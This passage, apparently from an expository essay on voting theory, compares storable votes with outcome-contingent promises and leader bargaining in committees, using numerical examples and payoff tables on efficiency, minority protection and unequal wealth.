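Suppose each supporter's intensity on proposal 2 is 3 instead of 2. Each supporter is now harder to lure away, so she has to promise only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. With promises, the majority gets 19.5 and the minority gets 4.5. With storable votes, the minority still wins proposal 3 and gets 6, while the majority gets 18.

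More generally, if the supporters' intensity on proposal 2 is v, where v is between 4/3 and 4, they promise 6 − 1.5v. The minority's total is then 9 − 1.5v, which equals 6 only when v is 2. Under storable votes, the minority's payoff depends on how much it values the decisions it wins, while under promises the payoff also depends on how close the minority could come to overturning the decisions it loses.

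The difference is much larger if one side has more at stake overall. Suppose the opponents' intensities are 10, 20 and 30, as in an earlier variation. Members have equal stocks of votes whatever their overall stakes, so if they use their votes as before, the minority again wins only proposal 3. The total payoff is 15 + 60 = 75. With promises, the opponents can defeat all three proposals by compensating the supporters with 9, 6 and 3. The majority gets 18, the same as under majority rule, and the minority keeps 102. The total is 120, which is the first best.

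### What each method needs

| | Storable votes | Outcome-contingent promises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | At least two | One is enough |
| Knowledge of others' intensities | How likely different values are | Exact values |
| Enforcement | A record of the votes each member has left | Binding promises that members cannot reduce without consent |
| Something to transfer | Nothing except votes | Money, favours or amendments |
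| Coordination | Helpful, especially to a majority | Necessary |

If proposal 3 were the only item on the agenda, storable votes would be useless to its opponents, since they would have no other decision to take votes from. The opponents could still promise the supporters a benefit for rejecting it.

Storable votes are easier to run than promises, because a member who stores a vote needs only an accurate record of how many she has. Casella compares storable votes with vote trading, in which members have to find partners, outbid rivals and enforce promises about the future. How they do this depends on further rules, each of which gives somebody a chance to manipulate the result. Outcome-contingent promises also depend on rules that can be manipulated in this way.

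Promises also require more coordination. An opponent who paid the full 3 to defeat proposal 3 would gain nothing, so the two opponents must agree on how to split the payment. With storable votes, each can put her votes on proposal 3 without consulting the other, because it is the top priority for both.

### When intensities are private

The calculation above gives promises an advantage by assuming that everyone knows how much everyone else cares. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, study payments when people lack this knowledge. A majority and a minority disagree about a single decision, and each group has a leader who knows only how strongly her own group cares. The leaders can trade votes for money. Since each leader acts for her whole group, buying the deciding votes amounts to paying the other group for the decision.

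If the leaders do not trade, the majority wins, so its leader is like the owner of a good who may sell it. A 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no bargaining procedure can guarantee the first best in this situation if both leaders are free to walk away. In the auction that Casella and colleagues use, intensities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The majority's leader does best to ask for what the decision is worth to her group, while the minority's leader does best to offer half of what it is worth to hers. The minority therefore wins only if it cares at least twice as much as the majority, which happens a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in the first best.

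In the earlier example of three members against two, with shared intensities and two proposals, storable votes also let the minority win a quarter of the time. To compare the two methods, we give each group's intensity equal weight, as Casella and colleagues do for the leaders. The table shows expected payoffs per decision, including payments.

| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
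| Storable votes | 0.406 | 0.156 | 0.563 |
| Bargaining between leaders | 0.542 | 0.083 | 0.625 |
| First best | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Bargaining closes three-quarters of the gap between majority rule and the first best, while storable votes close three-eighths. Bargaining does better because the leaders' offers always concern the current decision. With storable votes, half of the minority's wins come on the second proposal, where the votes reflect how members felt about the first.

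The minority nevertheless does almost twice as well with storable votes as with bargaining, because it does not have to pay for its wins. The majority prefers bargaining even to majority rule, since its leader sells a decision only for more than it is worth to her group. A committee would therefore choose bargaining if it wants the largest total, and storable votes if it wants to protect its minority. These figures are based on the assumption that leaders act faithfully for their groups and know how strongly their members feel.

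Bargaining works best between groups of equal size, because each has an even chance of winning without a trade and so neither starts with control of the decision. In the auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other group's bid. A leader whose group has intensity v should bid (1 + 2v)/6. This bid rises with v, so the group that cares more always wins. In the experiment, groups of equal size did better than under majority rule but usually fell short of the first best.

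### Unequal wealth

Promises favour members who have more to give. If the two opponents in the example had nothing to offer, they could not use promises to get proposal 3 rejected or to persuade a supporter to oppose proposal 2. All three proposals would pass without any promises, giving payoffs of 18 and 0, as under majority rule. With storable votes, the payoffs could still be 15 and 6.

Smaller differences in wealth can also change a decision. Suppose the benefits are in money, and losing a given sum hurts an opponent three times as much as it hurts a supporter. An opponent with an intensity of 3 on proposal 3 would then pay at most 1 to defeat it. The two opponents could raise 2, but the supporters would need 3, so the proposal would pass even though the opponents have twice as much at stake. The supporters would still have to promise the opponents 1.5 to keep the majority together.

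The same distortion affects quadratic voting when members pay in money. Casella and Macé describe Jon Eguia and Dimitrios Xefteris's finding that a voter's influence depends on the strength of her preference divided by how much she values a little extra wealth, so if two voters care equally, the richer one has more influence.

Casella's 2002 working paper leaves out payments between members because, she argues, unequal wealth and limits on borrowing would make political influence unequal, which would be unfair, usually inefficient and politically unacceptable. Equal vote budgets avoid this problem as long as members cannot sell their votes. Favours and amendments may depend less on personal wealth than payments do, but a senior member or committee chair will often have more of them to offer.

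### Who gains and who is left out

Storable votes give every member a stock that nobody else can take away, but promises, like vote trades, can leave somebody out. In the example, Lazrak and Zhang's conditions fix the total payment on each proposal but not how the two opponents divide it. The majority could promise all 3 on proposal 2 to one opponent, and the other opponent could pay all 3 on proposal 3. The first would then get 6 points and the second 0, which is what the second would get under majority rule. With storable votes, each would get 3.

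With promises, how much compensation the losers receive depends on how easily they could have changed the result. The supporters of proposal 3 have enough votes to pass it, so when it fails they get back everything they lose. On proposal 2, the opponents lose 4 and get back 3. On proposal 1, its opponents lose 2 and get nothing back, because they cannot threaten the proposal. Storable votes compensate losers only by leaving the winners with fewer votes for other decisions, which is worth nothing after the last decision.

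A supporter who cares little about a proposal may profit from promises. Suppose the three supporters of proposal 2 have intensities of 0.5, 2 and 3.5 instead of 2 each. The two stronger supporters must promise a total of 3.5. The weakest pays nothing and may receive up to 0.5, because the opponents would find her the easiest to win over. Under storable votes, nobody pays her, but she can use her own votes on something she cares about more and let her allies defend the proposal.

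Promises also make the decision more predictable. If members can coordinate and cannot withdraw, no group can overturn the first best. With storable votes, both the result in the example and the much worse outcome, which totals only 11 points, withstand changes by any one member but not by a group.

The norm against withdrawing promises without consent serves a permanent majority's interests on only some proposals. In the five-member example, the three supporters would welcome promises on proposal 3, where they get full compensation. But on proposal 2, they would do better if the committee banned promises, because they could then pass it without paying. A systematic minority may therefore find a fixed rule about votes more dependable than a norm about promises, provided the majority cannot repeal the rule.

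### Promises about stored votes

A committee could allow both methods, but nobody seems to have published a full model of the combination. Casella excludes payments between members, and Lazrak and Zhang study a single decision on which everyone has one vote.

The closest work concerns members who pool their budgets under quadratic voting. In an example from Casella and Macé, two members are on the same side of two issues but care most about different ones. Each plans to use four credits on her own priority, which gives it two votes, and none on the other issue. If each instead uses one credit on each issue, both issues still get two votes, and each member saves two credits. Casella and Macé liken this to logrolling and wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, no one had analyzed it precisely.

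Georgescu and colleagues later proposed a model of such deals. They object that Glen Weyl's earlier analysis, in which a colluding group maximises its members' joint payoff, assumes that members are selfless. In their model, no member may use more credits than she would if she voted independently. The two members in the example meet this condition, since each uses two credits instead of four. Under ordinary storable votes, the same swap would save nothing, because each additional vote uses the same number of credits.

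Casella and Macé also mention *Negotiable votes* (2019), in which members vote on several issues and can make one another binding promises of payment. These promises help sustain efficient outcomes, but members have no budget of votes to store.

We can combine the two theories ourselves to see part of what might happen. Suppose the committee uses Casella's original rule and votes only on proposal 1 and then proposal 3. The supporters cast their votes on proposal 1, and the opponents save theirs. When proposal 3 comes up, each opponent has two votes and each supporter has one, so the opponents hold four of the seven votes.

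Lazrak and Zhang's test still works for a final decision if we count votes instead of members. The supporters would need to win over an opponent to pass proposal 3. She would lose 3 if it passed, and the three supporters together would gain only 3, so no offer could make all four better off. The opponents can therefore defeat the proposal without promising anything. If each member had one vote, the opponents would have had to promise 3.

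The committee rejects proposal 3 in either case. If promises work perfectly, the saved votes affect only who pays whom. Members might then save votes for their bargaining value, even when they expect to care little about the decisions ahead. The number of votes they cast would then reveal less about how strongly they feel. Saved votes could also make the committee easier for an outsider to buy, because two members could now decide the result instead of three.

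Members could also promise to use their votes in a particular way, but this can backfire if the other side finds out. Suppose all three proposals are on one ballot and each member has three votes. The supporters publicly commit to casting seven votes on proposal 3 and one on each of the others. The opponents can then defeat proposals 1 and 2 by casting three votes on each. The supporters win only proposal 3, which they care about least, and get 3 points. A secret agreement would avoid this, but the supporters could enforce it only if they could check how each of them had voted. They couldn't do that in a committee that keeps individual votes secret to prevent bribery.
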